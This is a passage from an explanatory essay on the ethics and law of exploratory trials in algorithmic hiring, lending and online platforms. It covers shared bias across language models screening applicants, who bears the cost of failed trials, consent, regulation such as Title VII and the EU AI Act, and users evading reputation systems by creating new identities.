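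Buying from different suppliers may not provide separate opinions either. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had open-weight language models from ten providers choose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. By this measure, the raw models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models excluded 17.3 percent.

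For comparison, ten models choosing independently at random would exclude about 1 percent of applicants this way, and ten that always agreed would exclude about half, because each pairing has one loser. The ten models were therefore far from independent. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which employers want. But the finished models also shared a bias against older applicants, excluding 20.1 percent of them, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones.

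Older graduates are hardly newcomers, so this does not show a common bias against people with short records. It does weaken the case for relying on a variety of models. If ten models start with similar beliefs, an applicant whom one of them undervalues is less likely to be judged fairly by the other nine than if the models learned independently, as the theorem assumes.

### When a trial goes badly

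A failed trial can also hurt the person who got it. About two thirds of the people to whom Monedo lent at random fell at least three months behind. The company got useful data, but these borrowers were left with debts they were struggling to pay and probably bad marks on their credit records. The South African experiment suggests that a trial loan can be good for people near the cutoff. When a lender tries people further down the list, it gets information at the expense of those who default.

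Workers can lose in a similar way, since honest public records help newcomers on average but hurt some of them. In Pallais's experiment, people with a rating of one or two earned $23 less over the next two months than the control group, though they might have earned less anyway. The evidence from detailed comments is cleaner because she assigned them at random. Among workers with good ratings, a comment saying they had missed a deadline lowered their earnings by about $35, while a comment saying they had met it raised their earnings by about $24.

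A newcomer may also fail because the trial was unfair. A manager who resents the algorithm's choice of an unfamiliar candidate can give that person the hardest clients and no help. The failure then enters the data as evidence against later applicants with similar backgrounds.

Customers also bear some of the risk. A client who gets a new translator instead of the established one is less likely to be satisfied, while later clients benefit from what the system learns. This matters far more for a medical treatment than for a short video. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue that the ethics of AI systems that run such experiments autonomously is an urgent concern, because these systems are reaching services that large populations depend on, including transport.

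Members of small groups also bear more of the exploration, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of trials and hardly at all on the size of the group. Suppose a lender wants 100 trial loans to estimate a group's repayment rate with a standard error of about four percentage points. One in ten applicants gets a trial loan in a group of 1,000, but everybody does in a group of 100. Members of the small group benefit if the trial is an interview, but if it is an expensive loan that many of them will not manage to repay, the harm falls mostly on them. Raghavan and colleagues showed that one group's presence can lower another's rewards in ways that no algorithm can always avoid.

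### Consent and limits on the stakes

Job applicants and borrowers have at least asked for the opportunity. They could reasonably expect to know that the offer is a trial, how long it will last, what counts as success and who will see the result. Such consent gives little protection to someone who badly needs money, so the size of the possible loss matters more.

The example lender could make trial loans of $25 instead of $100. If its gains and losses shrink in proportion, ten trials would cost it $25 in total instead of $100 and pay for themselves after about 60 more applicants instead of 240. Each borrower who defaults would owe a quarter as much. But people who repay $25 may not repay $100, so the lender would have to raise the amount in steps.

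A lender could agree not to tell credit agencies about defaults on trial loans. Reporting only the successes would protect people who default, while those who repay would still get the main benefit, a record other lenders can see. But credit files would be less informative, since a blank one could mean either no loan or a failed one.

Users of a platform have usually agreed only to its terms of service. In *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) examined the dispute over an experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of people's feeds. They found that advocates and critics of such research argued from different analogies. This may be one reason the dispute was hard to settle, since a critic can see a medical trial in a test that an engineer considers ordinary product development.

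It would be unreasonable to ask permission for most exploration, such as showing someone an unpopular cooking video. A platform could instead limit how much worse an untested option may be expected to be, spread trials evenly across users, and ask permission when the option could affect someone's health, money or sleep. Under that rule, the bedtime campaign that kept people awake would have required permission. In the translator example, the marketplace could tell the client that the translator is new and charge less, which would also put the cost of the trial on the business that keeps the information.

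Outside review can impose limits that an allocator would not choose. The university committee that reviewed Pallais's experiment allowed low ratings but limited detailed comments to workers rated four or higher, because it was concerned about harm from negative evaluations. A firm that runs similar trials as part of its normal business generally has no such committee.

### What the law allows

In hiring, whether an exploration bonus is legal depends largely on the data used to calculate it. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits *disparate treatment*, which means treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. A 1991 amendment also prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. A bonus that is larger because an applicant is Black would be hard to defend under either rule. When Li and colleagues hid race and gender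 from their algorithm, Black and Hispanic applicants still received about a proportional share of interviews. That version is legally safer, though a court might still ask whether the algorithm used an unusual school or work history as a proxy for race.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, and a random draw is a poor reason. A lender can largely avoid this problem by exploring in only one direction, approving some people its scorecard would reject but never rejecting anyone it would approve. Every refusal is then still based on the score. An employer with one interview slot cannot do this, because giving the slot to a newcomer takes it from someone else.

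The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers and users have duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. None of the duties rules out exploration, and good records would make it easier to check who gets the trials. But human oversight could hinder exploration if recruiters overrule every unfamiliar recommendation.

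### Starting again under a new name

An exploration bonus rewards people for having no record, so anyone with a bad record has a reason to discard it. With the earlier bonus of one standard deviation, a single failure puts the new translator behind the incumbent, but replacing the account with a new one would put the translator back in front. Someone who satisfies only 30 clients in 100 could keep getting every job by doing this whenever their score fell below the incumbent's. The marketplace would lose about 0.3 successes per job until it noticed.

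Drawing lots among newcomers encourages a similar trick. If 100 people compete for ten trials, each has a 10 percent chance. If one of them enters under 20 names while everyone else uses one, that person's chance of getting at least one trial rises to about 85 percent.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reports an analysis by Friedman and Resnick of what happens when people can easily take new names. Members of the community must distrust newcomers, which is inefficient, because otherwise people would misbehave and start again under a new name. In the translator example, a new account would have to rank no higher than the worst record a translator might want to abandon. An honest newcomer would then get no work, for a reason unrelated to greedy allocation or poor estimates.

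A deposit would make new accounts costly, but it brings back Terviö's problem, because the newcomers who most need a trial may be unable to pay. The allocator may also be tempted to keep the money. An employer that holds a worker's bond can profit by reporting bad work, which Pallais gives as one reason such bonds are rare in labour markets.

Prost's own design, MagMell, relies on vouching and a probation period. It also ranks authors by the weakest of several signals, so inflating one does not help. In simulations with invented data, this lowered the rank of networks of fake identities, but it also made the ranking of honest authors reflect their quality less accurately. Such a rule could be particularly hard on newcomers, who lack some of the signals.

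Hedden and Raghavan note that a single shared algorithm can make gaming it more attractive, since one trick works everywhere. Averaging many different assessments reduces the reward for fooling any one of them. Neither arrangement stops someone from returning under a new identity.

Platforms can discourage people from starting over under new names, without shutting out newcomers, by giving each person a free identifier that cannot be replaced. Friedman and Resnick showed that standard cryptography can provide such identifiers, so a marketplace could confirm that a translator has only one account without learning who the translator is. Banks and employers already check identity, so they have less reason to worry about this kind of gaming. A platform that lets anyone sign up with an email address has to choose between checking identities, distrusting new accounts and paying for some fraudulent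 trials.
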